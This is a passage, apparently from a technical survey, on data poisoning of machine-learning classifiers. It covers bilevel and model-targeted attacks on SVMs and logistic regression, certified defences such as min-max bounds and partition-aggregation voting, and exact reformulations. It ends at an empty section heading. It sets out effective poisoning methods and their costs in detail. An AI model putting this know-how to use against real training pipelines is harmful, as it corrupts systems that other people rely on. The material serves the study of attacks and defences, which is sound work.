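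For larger models, the main obstacle is the Hessian. With $p$ parameters it has $p^2$ entries, and the time to invert it grows as $p^3$. A linear classifier for MNIST images has 785 parameters and a Hessian of about 600,000 entries, but a network with a million parameters would have a trillion. The attacker can avoid the inversion by solving $(\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{in}})\,v = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}$ for the single vector $v$. This requires only Hessian-vector products, and the attacker can approximate each one from two gradients. Researchers are still looking for better approximations, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) includes data poisoning among its tests.

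The formula also requires training to converge closely to a minimum, which is hard to ensure for a neural network. Unrolling avoids this requirement by differentiating through the training steps.

### Local optima and joint effects

Choosing the poison is a non-convex problem even though training an SVM is convex, so following the hypergradient leads only to a nearby local maximum of the validation loss. If $z$ in the one-parameter model is limited to values between $-10$ and $8$, an attacker who starts at $z = 1$ ends at $z = 8$ with a loss of 0.32, although $z = -10$ would give 0.5.

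Optimising several points one at a time can also miss a better combination. If the same attacker has two poisoned values, both at $8$, the loss is 1.06. Moving both to $-10$ would raise it to 1.65, but moving only one makes the two nearly cancel out and lowers the loss to 0.02. The attacker therefore leaves both where they are, even after checking the entire range for each. Moving both at once by gradient steps would not help here, because the gradient points away from $-10$, but it can find other combinations that single moves miss.

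Biggio and colleagues optimised their points one after another and left to future work how to optimise them simultaneously and how to choose which examples to copy. Muñoz-González and colleagues also move one point while holding the others fixed, but describe making several passes so that each point can adjust to the rest. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* uses the optimality condition to turn the two nested problems into one, as a starting point for seeking a global optimum.

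### Aiming at a chosen model

The attacker can also aim for particular parameters instead of particular outputs. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, let the attacker choose a target parameter vector $\theta_{\text{target}}$ and alter the features of the existing training examples from $X$ to $X'$. The attacker's problem is

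$$
\min_{X'} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \theta^*(X') - \theta_{\text{target}} \big\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big\lVert X' - X \big\rVert^2 .
$$

The first term is the squared distance between the trained model and the target. The second is a penalty for changing the data, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives it. Because this penalty depends directly on the data, the term $\nabla_{D_p} L_{\text{out}}$ in the hypergradient is no longer zero.

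An attacker can use a target model for either of the earlier aims, by picking parameters that make the model classify badly in general or misclassify one input. The objective itself then needs no validation data or adversarial label. However, many models may make the error the attacker wants, and the one the attacker picks may be harder to reach than the others.

Mei and Zhu contrast their method, which changes all the examples together, with the "greedy" attack of Biggio and colleagues, which changes one point at a time. Their method requires a convex learning problem and continuous features, so it does not cover attacks that change class labels.

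In one experiment, the attacker wanted an SVM trained on 1,600 wines, with 11 features each, to treat alcohol as the only feature that matters to quality. Mei and Zhu obtained this target model by training another SVM on labels that depended only on alcohol. Their attack reached the target with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method that moved each example just far enough to fit the target model. In a second experiment, the attacker wanted a spam filter based on logistic regression to ignore the word "credit". The optimised attack took an effort of 232, while deleting the word from all 4,601 emails took 390.

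A third experiment shows how strongly the cost term affects the form of the poison. The data were the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to them falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wanted to hide this warming trend by altering the records. When the cost was the sum of squared changes, the best attack flattened the line by changing nearly every year slightly. With the sum of absolute changes, the best attack changed only the last year, by a large amount. If the slope is exactly $-0.1$, the first attack changes no year by more than 5 days, while the second adds about 172 days of ice to a single year. Mei and Zhu suggest that human analysts could look for such extreme items.

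They do not establish how much poison a given target requires. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020, formally published in 2021), Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues study this question for an attacker who can only add examples. They also say that Mei and Zhu's method suffers from bad local optima, although Mei and Zhu state that their SVM problem is convex.

The attack by Suya and colleagues builds up the poison step by step. The attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison so far, finds the example on which this model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most, and adds that example to the poison. They prove that, if the loss is convex and the learner uses suitable regularisation (a penalty on extreme parameters), the trained model gets arbitrarily close to any attainable target. A target is attainable if training on some set of permitted examples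 would produce it. After $T$ added examples, the trained model's loss exceeds the target's on any possible example by at most

$$
\epsilon = \frac{\alpha(T) + L(\theta_{\text{target}}; D) - L(\theta_{\text{clean}}; D)}{\gamma\, T},
$$

where $\theta_{\text{clean}}$ is the model trained on clean data, $\gamma$ is a constant for the given target, and $\alpha(T)$ grows no faster than $\log T$. The gap therefore shrinks towards zero. It shrinks sooner for a target that fits the clean data well.

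They also prove a lower bound on the number of poisoned examples needed to reach the target exactly. Without the regularisation terms, and with $L$ as a sum over examples and $\ell$ as the loss on one example, it is

$$
|D_p| \;\ge\; \frac{L(\theta_{\text{target}}; D) - L(\theta; D)}{\max_{x,y}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta_{\text{target}}; x, y)\big]}
$$

for any rival model $\theta$ that makes the denominator positive. The numerator is the rival's advantage on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poisoned example can do to offset it. In the one-parameter model with a target of 1.5 and values up to 10, the highest such bound is about 1.59, so the attacker needs at least two poisoned values, and two are indeed enough.

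The researchers compared this bound with the number of examples their attack used against linear SVMs. On census data, where the attacker wanted the model to classify a group of low-income people as high-income, the attack used 12 to 16 per cent more examples than the bound. On two sets of images, where the attacker wanted general damage, it sometimes used about twice as many as the bound, so a more efficient attack may exist.

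Suya and colleagues ran one of their image tests on the digits 1 and 7, as Biggio and colleagues had, but with 13,007 training images instead of 100. Adding 1,737 poisoned images, about 13 per cent of the clean number, raised the error rate from 1.1 to 5.4 per cent. Biggio and colleagues' 2012 attack had a much larger effect with a single image among a hundred. The attacks differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the tiny training set probably contributed a lot to the earlier result.

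The convergence proof shows that the attacker can reach a chosen target, but not that the target is the best one. Suya and colleagues choose the target with a heuristic, so the original bilevel problem remains unsolved. With logistic regression, the attacker also cannot be sure of finding the most useful example at each step. Even so, the attack on logistic regression cut accuracy on one group in the census data to 0.5 per cent, while an earlier model-targeted attack with the same number of examples left it at 95.8 per cent.

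### Is the bilevel problem necessary?

In the attack on SVMs, the attacker must retrain the model after every small movement of the poisoned points. Cinà, Vascon and colleagues argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) that this retraining is unnecessary for linear classifiers. Their heuristic finds the region where examples of one class are densest and places poisoned examples there with the other class's label. A flat boundary can then no longer separate the two classes. The attacker needs a sample of similar data, but not the training set or the victim's model.

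They also reduce the number of variables by building each poisoned image as a weighted combination of existing images. For MNIST, 15 weights were enough to replace 784 pixel values. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they found that 30 weights worked best in place of 3,072 values.

Cinà and colleagues compared the heuristic with the 2012 attack on SVMs and with a later bilevel attack on logistic regression. They used 400 training images for each pair of digits and 300 for each pair of photograph classes. They say the heuristic reduced accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks did, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak ($C = 100$). The heuristic was always faster. The table gives the mean time in seconds to produce enough poison to make up 20 per cent of the training data.

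| Classifier and images | Bilevel, $C = 1$ | Heuristic, $C = 1$ | Bilevel, $C = 100$ | Heuristic, $C = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, 4 and 0 | 123 | 11 | 149 | 11 |
| SVM, 9 and 8 | 132 | 11 | 168 | 11 |
| SVM, frog and ship | 116 | 7 | 40 | 7 |
| SVM, horse and ship | 79 | 6 | 47 | 6 |
| Logistic regression, 4 and 0 | 261 | 11 | 460 | 11 |
| Logistic regression, 9 and 8 | 285 | 11 | 458 | 11 |
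| Logistic regression, frog and ship | 16,851 | 9 | 6,386 | 9 |
| Logistic regression, horse and ship | 17,789 | 7 | 7,030 | 7 |

The heuristic was between about 6 and more than 2,600 times faster than the bilevel attack. In the most extreme case, the bilevel attack took almost five hours and the heuristic took less than seven seconds.

This is good evidence that an attacker who wants general damage to a small linear classifier doesn't need to solve the bilevel problem. It is weaker evidence against the bilevel formulation itself, because a true solution would give at least as high a validation loss as any other permitted poison, including the heuristic's. When the heuristic does more damage, the bilevel attack probably stopped at a local optimum, although higher validation loss does not always mean lower test accuracy.

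Cinà and colleagues leave non-linear models to future work, and their experiments do not cover attacks on a chosen input. The heuristic's poison may also be easy to spot. Gulciftci and Gursoy observed that the poisoned examples lie close to one another and near the average of the class they invade. They designed four defences around these properties, and two identified the poison perfectly on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They built the defences for this attack, so the result does not show whether poison from a bilevel attack would be harder to detect.

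## A strict min-max problem that bounds the damage

For untargeted attacks, the strict min-max problem can approximate the most damage that any attacker could do. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) used it to study learners that discard outliers and then train a classifier by minimising a convex loss.

In this set-up, the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned examples to $n$ clean training examples, knowing both the clean data and the learner's whole procedure. The learner trains only on examples in an admissible set $\mathcal{F}$.

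### From test loss to one shared function

The attacker wants the trained model $\theta^*(D_p)$ to have a high loss on new inputs. Steinhardt and colleagues replace this loss, step by step, with quantities that are roughly equal or larger, until the attacker is maximising the same function that the learner is minimising. Below, $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $L$ is the sum of the losses over a set.

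If the model does not overfit, its average loss on new inputs is close to its average loss on the clean training data, $\tfrac{1}{n}L(\theta; D)$. The loss on an example is never negative, so including the poisoned examples in the sum cannot lower it:

$$
\tfrac{1}{n} L(\theta; D) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{n} L(\theta; D \cup D_p).
$$

Now suppose that the filter removes no clean examples that matter. The learner then trains on $D \cup D_p$, with every poisoned example in $\mathcal{F}$, and $\theta^*(D_p)$ is by definition the model that makes the right-hand side as small as possible. Therefore

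$$
\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \tfrac{1}{n} L\big(\theta^*(D_p); D\big) \;\le\; \max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \, \min_{\theta} \, \tfrac{1}{n} L(\theta; D \cup D_p) \;=\; M .
$$

The left side is a bilevel problem, and the right side is a strict min-max problem with value $M$.

Computing $M$ directly would mean searching over whole sets of poisoned examples. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this by exchanging the order of the players. Letting the attacker move second can only raise the value, and it makes the attacker's choice much simpler. Once $\theta$ is fixed, the poisoned examples no longer affect one another, and the attacker does best by using the admissible example with the highest loss $\varepsilon n$ times over. This gives

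$$
M \;\le\; \min_{\theta} U(\theta), \qquad
U(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{n} L(\theta; D) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y).
$$

Every $\theta$, even one that no learner would choose, gives a valid upper bound $U(\theta)$, so we only need to find a $\theta$ that makes $U(\theta)$ low. Minimising $U$ is a convex problem whenever $\ell$ is convex in $\theta$, whatever the shape of $\mathcal{F}$.

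### A bound and an attack from the same run

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary model. In each round, it finds the admissible example on which the current model has the highest loss, then changes the model slightly to reduce the loss on the clean data and on that example. It also computes $U(\theta)$ each round. After $\varepsilon n$ rounds, the lowest value of $U(\theta)$, called $U^*$, is the upper bound, and the examples found form a candidate attack.

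Training a model on the clean data plus these examples gives a lower bound on $M$, because the attacker could have chosen exactly this poison. $M$ therefore lies between two numbers that the researchers can compute:

$$
\tfrac{1}{n} L(\tilde\theta; D \cup D_p) \;\le\; M \;\le\; U^*,
$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the model trained on the candidate attack.

The gap between the two depends on the regret of the algorithm that updates the model. In online learning, a player picks a $\theta$ in each round and then incurs a loss. Regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best single $\theta$ over all the rounds. Here the loss in each round is $U(\theta)$, so the player's average loss is at least $U^*$. The best single $\theta$ is $\tilde\theta$, and its average loss is exactly the lower bound. The gap is therefore at most the average regret, $\text{Regret}(\varepsilon n)/(\varepsilon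 n)$. For the algorithm in the paper, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of poisoned examples, given a suitable step size.

### What the certificate assumes

The argument requires a convex loss. With a non-convex loss, the attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum and leave the learner with a higher loss than $\min_\theta$ gives. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their method might still generate useful attacks on such models, but the upper bounds would not hold. The bounds therefore do not apply to ordinary neural networks, though they can apply to a convex classifier trained on features from a fixed network.

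The set $\mathcal{F}$ must also be fixed in advance. If the filter estimates what is normal from data that already contain poison, the attacker influences $\mathcal{F}$ as well as the model. An upper bound still exists, but it is harder to compute, and the candidate attack is no longer guaranteed to come close to it.

The other two assumptions are the approximations in the derivation. First, the filter must keep the clean examples, or removing them must make little difference. Second, training loss must be close to test loss, which the learner can arrange by limiting the size of the parameters. The possible gap between the two losses grows with that limit and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

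The method requires the clean data, which a learner who fears poisoning presumably does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offer it for assessing a defence at the design stage, using known data sets, and not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

### Images and film reviews

The experiments applied the method to linear SVMs on two image datasets and two text datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten ones and sevens. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, with each photograph represented by 2,048 features from an existing image network. IMDB, one of the text datasets, contains reviews labelled by sentiment, with one feature for each of 89,527 words.

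The tests used an "oracle" filter, which removed examples too far from the true average of their class. A real learner doesn't have access to the true averages, so if the oracle filter fails, a realistic filter of the same type will probably do worse. An SVM's hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified example, so an upper limit on the average loss is also an upper limit on the error rate.

| Data | Clean training examples | Poison added | Upper bound on error | Highest error from a tested attack |
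|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 30% | 7% | 4% or less |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 30% | 10% | 4% or less |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 3% | well above the attack | 23% |

The bound is informative on the two image sets. If the approximations hold, no attack covered by the bound could push the error rate on MNIST-1-7 past 7 per cent, even with about 3,900 poisoned images added. The candidate attack reached the upper bound on the training loss, as the theory predicts. Except at small budgets, the model also fitted the poisoned examples almost perfectly, so they added very little to the training loss, and the loss on the clean data was nearly as high as the bound.

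Steinhardt and colleagues also tried flipping labels, which was too weak, and following the gradient of the test loss, which seemed to get stuck in local optima. Mei and Zhu's method may also get stuck in local optima, since the pair told Steinhardt and colleagues that their own claim of convexity was incorrect.

IMDB was much easier to attack. Adding 750 reviews raised the error rate from 12 to 23 per cent, even with the oracle filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words, which enlarge the admissible set without moving the two classes further apart. The upper bound was also much looser for IMDB. To compute it, they had to allow fractional values, even though a review either contains a word or does not, and they then used a rounding heuristic to turn the solution into possible reviews. The true worst case could therefore be well above 23 per cent.

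When the filter used class averages computed from the poisoned data, 30 per cent poison raised the error rate from 1 to 40 per cent on the MNIST-1-7 image dataset and from 1 to 22 per cent on the Dogfish image dataset. The 7 and 10 per cent bounds apply only to a fixed $\mathcal{F}$, so these results do not contradict them, but they show how much the bounds depend on that assumption. With at most 5 per cent poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both datasets as resilient.

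### A high shared loss without damage

The earlier median example showed that poison can raise the shared loss without making the trained model any worse. In the one-parameter model with nine clean zeros and a poisoned value between $-10$ and $10$, this happens even at the min-max optimum, and the bound is far too high. With half the squared error as the loss on each value, the shared function is

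$$
\underbrace{\tfrac{9}{2}\theta^2}_{\text{clean loss}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2}_{\text{poison loss}} .
$$

At $z = 10$ the learner chooses $\theta = 1$. The clean loss is then 4.5, the most the attacker can cause, and the poisoned value adds 40.5, for a total of 45.

The attacker could instead split the poison's weight equally between $10$ and $-10$. (This takes at least two poison values, but using two among 18 zeros only doubles all the sums.) The two halves cancel out, so the learner chooses $\theta = 0$. The shared loss rises to 50, which makes this the best possible attack by the strict min-max measure, but it does no damage because the clean loss is zero.

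The exchanged problem also gives 50. If the learner chooses $\theta$ first, the attacker picks the end farther from $\theta$, and the total loss is $\tfrac{9}{2}\theta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(|\theta| + 10)^2$. This is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where it equals 50. The bound is correct, since the clean loss never exceeds 50, but it is about eleven times the true maximum of 4.5.

The algorithm would tend towards the harmless attack. Suppose it starts at $\theta = 0$ and adds the value 10. The model moves up, which makes $-10$ the value with the highest loss, so the algorithm adds that next and the model moves back. Each new example is the worst one for the current model, but together the examples nearly cancel out.

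Whether this happens in practice depends on whether the model can fit the poison. The SVM on MNIST-1-7 could fit it, which is why the bound was tight. A model with one parameter cannot fit values at both ends, so the attacker can raise the shared loss with examples that the model cannot fit.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, which appeared in a journal in 2022, changed the objective to deal with this problem. The attacker first chooses "decoy" parameters, $\theta_{\text{decoy}}$, that perform badly on clean data. Every poisoned example must then have a low loss under the decoy as well as a high loss under the current model:

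$$
\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \; \min_{\theta} \; \tfrac{1}{n} L(\theta; D \cup D_p)
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}}; x, y) \le \tau \;\text{ for every } (x,y) \in D_p .
$$

The learner can now reduce the loss on the poison by moving towards the decoy, which raises the loss on clean data. In the one-parameter model with $\theta_{\text{decoy}} = 1$ and $\tau = 40.5$, values below $-8$ are no longer allowed, and the solution puts all the poison's weight at 10. The shared loss falls to 45, but the clean loss reaches its true maximum of 4.5.

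This makes the attack more like the one by Suya and colleagues, which also steers the learner towards a chosen model. But the value of the restricted problem no longer bounds the damage from poison that violates the new condition. The attacker must also find a good decoy, which solving the min-max problem does not help with.

The revised min-max attack is one of several in the paper. With 3 per cent poison, Koh and colleagues raised the error rate from 3 to 24 per cent on Enron, a set of emails for testing spam filters, and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB. The defences differ from the 2017 oracle filter, so these figures do not measure the effect of the new objective alone.

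### Why the bound does not protect a chosen input

An untargeted attacker tries to maximise the same kind of quantity that the learner minimises, the loss on correctly labelled data, so the derivation can replace two functions with one. A targeted attacker instead wants a low loss on the pair $(x_t, y_{\text{adv}})$. To rule out the attack, the learner would need a lower bound on that loss. Losses are never negative, but this gives only the useless bound of zero, and the learner's training objective does not contain the pair. Koh and colleagues also regard the min-max attack as suitable only for untargeted attacks.

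A bound on average error does not rule out a targeted attack. An error rate of at most 7 per cent allows up to 70 errors in every 1,000 images, and a targeted attacker needs only one. The step from training loss to test loss has the same weakness, because it holds for averages over many inputs, not for a particular image.

A certificate for a single prediction must instead guarantee that the model's answer for $x_t$ stays the same if the attacker makes fewer than a given number of changes to the training data. Within that limit, the attacker cannot obtain $y_{\text{adv}}$, whichever wrong label it wanted.

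### Training on separate parts and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain such certificates in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by changing how the learner trains. The learner divides the training set into $k$ separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or removing one example cannot move any other. To classify an input, the learner takes the answer that the largest number of models give.

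Each added or removed example affects only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. With $n_c$ votes for the winning class $c$, the answer is therefore safe against up to

$$
\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor
$$

insertions and deletions. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ adds 1 for classes that win ties against $c$, and the brackets round down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

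Suppose that 50 models classify a picture, and 30 vote for "cat", 16 for "dog" and 4 for "fox", with ties going to "cat". "Cat" leads "dog" by 14 votes, so seven insertions or deletions can at most produce a tie, which leaves the answer unchanged. An attacker who wants "fox" needs at least 14, because moving 13 votes from "cat" to "fox" would only tie them.

This proof doesn't require a convex loss, a filter or any assumption about where the test input comes from. It treats each model as a black box and makes the worst-case assumption that one poisoned example can make a model give any answer. The training procedure must be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds. The guarantee also applies if the training set already contains at most $\rho$ insertions and deletions, in which case training on the clean original would have given the same answer. The learner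 can therefore compute the certificate without clean data, whereas the 2017 method requires it.

The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The table shows the vote's accuracy without poisoning and the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified. The traffic signs come from a German benchmark with 43 classes.

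| Data | Models | Accuracy without poison | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models allows a larger lead, and $\rho$ can never exceed $k/2$, but each model is weaker and they disagree more often. On MNIST, 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each were individually right only half the time, but their vote was right 93 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models lowered both the accuracy and the certificate.

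These budgets are small. The best MNIST certificate covers changes to less than 1 per cent of the training set, and the best CIFAR-10 certificate covers 9 changes to 50,000 training images. Each certificate also applies to one test image at a time, so an attacker could use the whole budget against each image separately. Steinhardt and colleagues' certificates cover much larger budgets, of 30 per cent, but they concern average error on two-class problems with an oracle filter.

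### Recent certificates for single predictions

Several later methods keep the vote but get stronger guarantees from it. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, following a fixed plan. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, add a second round in which every model votes between the two leading classes. They report improvements of about 12 to 27 per cent over the best earlier certificates.

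There may be a limit to such gains. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) implies that if learners need at least $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples, where $N$, not $n$, is the size of the training set. If the conjecture holds, voting over separate parts is already within a constant factor of this limit, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible. The best way to improve the certificates would then be to find models that need less data.

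If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely use the features of the whole training set, and only the labels must be divided among the models. Levine and Feizi used this approach with 1,000 models to certify half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 label flips, with 89 per cent accuracy when the training data was not poisoned.

Large pretrained models reduce the need for data further. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) certifies classifiers that adapt such a model using only a few labelled examples. With three poisoned examples, its method gave correct, certified answers for 96 per cent of images on CIFAR-FS, a standard test for learning from few examples, compared with 72 per cent for an earlier method, FCert. The guarantee presumably does not cover poisoned pretraining data.

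In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) question the worst-case assumption that one changed label can change a model's vote. They compute how many label flips each model can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would change the result of the vote. On CIFAR-10, 10 models certified in this way tolerated up to 26.5 per cent more label flips, in the median, than 1,000 models did. The main results cover changed labels but not added images, and they use an idealised neural network with infinitely wide layers, whose training is mathematically equivalent to a simpler, convex problem.

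*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) uses global optimisation to certify a single model trained in the standard way, so the data doesn't have to be divided. However, exact methods like this need a lot of computation. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier one for label flipping is practical only with a few hundred training examples.

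## Logistic regression and the search for a provably worst attack

To prove that a known attack does the most damage possible for its budget, researchers need an exact solution to the attacker's problem or a close upper limit on the damage. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt look for both in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*. They attack logistic regression models with 5 to 58 parameters, which is tiny by modern standards. They usually found harmful attacks in less than a second, but an hour of computing was never enough to prove that an attack was the worst possible.

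### A learner with exactly one solution

The attacker adds $q$ poisoned examples to $n$ clean ones. Costa and colleagues fix the labels of the poisoned examples in advance, so the attacker chooses only their $d$ features, each between 0 and 1. The problem is

$$
\max_{x_1,\dots,x_q \in [0,1]^d} \; L(\theta^*; D)
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\theta^* = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\theta} \; L(\theta; D \cup D_p) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,
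$$

where $L$ is the sum of the logistic losses over a set of examples. This is an untargeted attack in which the attacker scores the model on the clean training data. The upper bound from 2017 replaced that score with the loss on the joined data, but here the attacker's objective stays as it is.

The term $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters. It also guarantees that training has exactly one solution. Without it, the loss is convex but may be flat in some directions. If two features are always equal, for example, only the sum of their parameters affects the predictions, so every way of dividing that sum gives the same loss. If a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, there is no solution at all, because scaling up the parameters that define the boundary always lowers the loss.

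The penalty has a second derivative of $2\lambda$ in every direction, so the learner's objective curves upwards by at least that much everywhere, a property called strong convexity. The objective therefore has a single lowest point, which is also the only point where its slope is zero. This lets the attacker replace the "arg min" with the zero-slope condition used to derive the hypergradient. The researchers pass this condition to a solver as a constraint instead of differentiating it, and the solver searches for the poison and the parameters together.

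### When training has several solutions

When training has several solutions, the optimistic convention breaks the tie in the attacker's favour and the pessimistic convention breaks it against the attacker. With $\Theta^*(D_p)$ for the set of all solutions, an attacker who maximises $L_{\text{out}}$ faces one of two problems:

$$
\text{optimistic:}\;\; \max_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; \max_{\theta \in \Theta^*(D_p)} L_{\text{out}}(\theta),
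\qquad
\text{pessimistic:}\;\; \max_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; \min_{\theta \in \Theta^*(D_p)} L_{\text{out}}(\theta).
$$

A defender who wants a guarantee should use the optimistic version, because it covers every solution that training might return.

The optimistic and pessimistic versions can give different results. Suppose a learner fits $y = \theta x$ by minimising the sum of absolute errors, and the clean data consist of one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The attacker adds an example with response 0 and a feature $p$ between 0 and 1, so the training loss is $|\theta - 1| + p|\theta|$. For any $p$ below 1, the learner still finds the correct $\theta = 1$. At $p = 1$, every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 gives the same loss. In the optimistic version, this tie is resolved in the attacker's favour, so the attacker uses $p = 1$, the learner ends at $\theta = 0$, and the prediction at $x = 1$ is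 off by 1. In the pessimistic version, the learner ends at $\theta = 1$ even when $p = 1$, so no permitted attack does any damage.

The solution also jumps, which causes trouble for any gradient-based method. Adding a penalty of $0.1\,\theta^2$ makes the solution unique and removes the jump. The solution then stays at 1 until $p = 0.8$ and falls steadily to 0 as $p$ rises to 1.

*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* uses a similar technique for inner problems that are convex but not strongly convex. Solla and Royset add a small squared penalty and a second smoothing term to the inner problem, solve this easier version approximately, and prove that the results approach stationary points of the original problem under certain conditions. At a stationary point, small moves bring no first-order improvement, but the point need not be a global optimum. A weaker form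 of the result holds if the best and worst inner solutions give the attacker the same score near the limit, so that the optimistic and pessimistic versions agree there.

### Isolating the difficult part

Replacing training with an equation leaves a single non-convex optimisation problem. Costa and colleagues rewrite it so that a solver can handle most of it easily.

For each example, let $s = -1$ if the label is 1 and $s = 1$ if it is 0, and let $u = s\,\theta \cdot x$. This number is positive when the model favours the wrong class. The loss on the example is $\varphi(u) = \log(1 + e^u)$. Its slope, $\varphi'(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$, equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. With $a$ for this probability, the condition for a trained model is

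$$
\sum_{i \in D} s_i a_i x_i + \sum_{k \in D_p} s_k a_k x_k + 2\lambda\theta = 0 .
$$

Each example pushes on the parameters in proportion to the model's error on it, and the penalty pulls them towards zero. At the solution, these forces balance.

The equation is hard because the relation between $a$ and $u$ is an S-shaped curve, and because the poisoned features are unknowns that multiply other unknowns, $a_k$ in the equation itself and $\theta$ inside $u_k$.

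To remove the S-shaped curve, the researchers use convex conjugacy, a standard way of pairing a convex function with a second one. The partner of $\varphi$ is $\varphi^*(a) = a\log a + (1-a)\log(1-a)$, and the two satisfy

$$
\varphi(u) + \varphi^*(a) - a u \;\ge\; 0,
$$

with equality only when $a = \varphi'(u)$. At $u = 0$, for example, the correct value is $a = 0.5$, and the left side is $0.693 - 0.693 = 0$. With the incorrect value $a = 0.8$, it is about 0.19.

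The solver can therefore treat every $a$ as a free number between 0 and 1, provided that the left sides, added up over all examples, come to no more than zero. Since none of them can be negative, they must all be exactly zero, and every $a$ is correct. This sum still contains the products $au$, but multiplying the balance equation by $\theta$ shows that they add up to $-2\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. The condition becomes

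$$
\sum_{D \cup D_p} \big[\varphi(u) + \varphi^*(a)\big] + 2\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \;\le\; 0 ,
$$

which is convex. The same identities turn the attacker's objective into a concave function, the convenient shape for a maximisation.

The remaining step is a change of variables. In place of the poisoned features $x_k$, the solver looks for $h_k = a_k x_k$. The balance equation is now linear, the limits on the features become $0 \le h_k \le a_k$, and dividing $h_k$ by $a_k$ recovers the poisoned example. The only non-convex conditions left are

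$$
a_k u_k = s_k\, \theta \cdot h_k \qquad \text{for each poisoned example } k .
$$

The derivation is exact, so the new problem has the same optimal value as the original. All the remaining difficulty comes from products of two variables, which only the poisoned examples contribute. In the test on Spambase, a collection of emails, the attacker adds 69 examples with 58 features each at a 5 per cent budget, which still gives 4,071 products.

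### Closing in from both sides

A global solver tracks two bounds on the loss an attack can cause. The primal bound is the loss from the best attack found so far, and the dual bound is a value that no permitted attack can exceed. The gap is the difference between the bounds divided by the primal bound, so a gap of zero proves that the best attack found is optimal.

To obtain a dual bound, the solver replaces each product $w = uv$ with a convex region that contains all its possible values. If $u$ and $v$ both lie between 0 and 1, the tightest such region is $\max(0, u + v - 1) \le w \le \min(u, v)$. At $u = v = 0.5$, this allows any $w$ from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. The relaxed problem is convex, and its solution gives an upper limit on the optimum. The solver then splits the range of a variable and repeats the process on each part, where the regions fit more closely. For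 example, splitting the range of $u$ at 0.5 makes the region exact at this point. This method, called spatial branch and bound, eventually gets as close to the optimum as the user wants, but the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

A much simpler upper bound needs no solver. The learner can always choose $\theta = 0$, which gives both classes a probability of one half and a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ on every example. Training never ends with a higher objective than $\theta = 0$ gives, so the clean loss cannot exceed $(n+q)\log 2$. This is the bound $U(\theta)$ from the min-max problem, multiplied by $n$ and evaluated at $\theta = 0$. Costa and colleagues judge the solver against a slightly sharper version.

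### Harmful attacks on eight datasets

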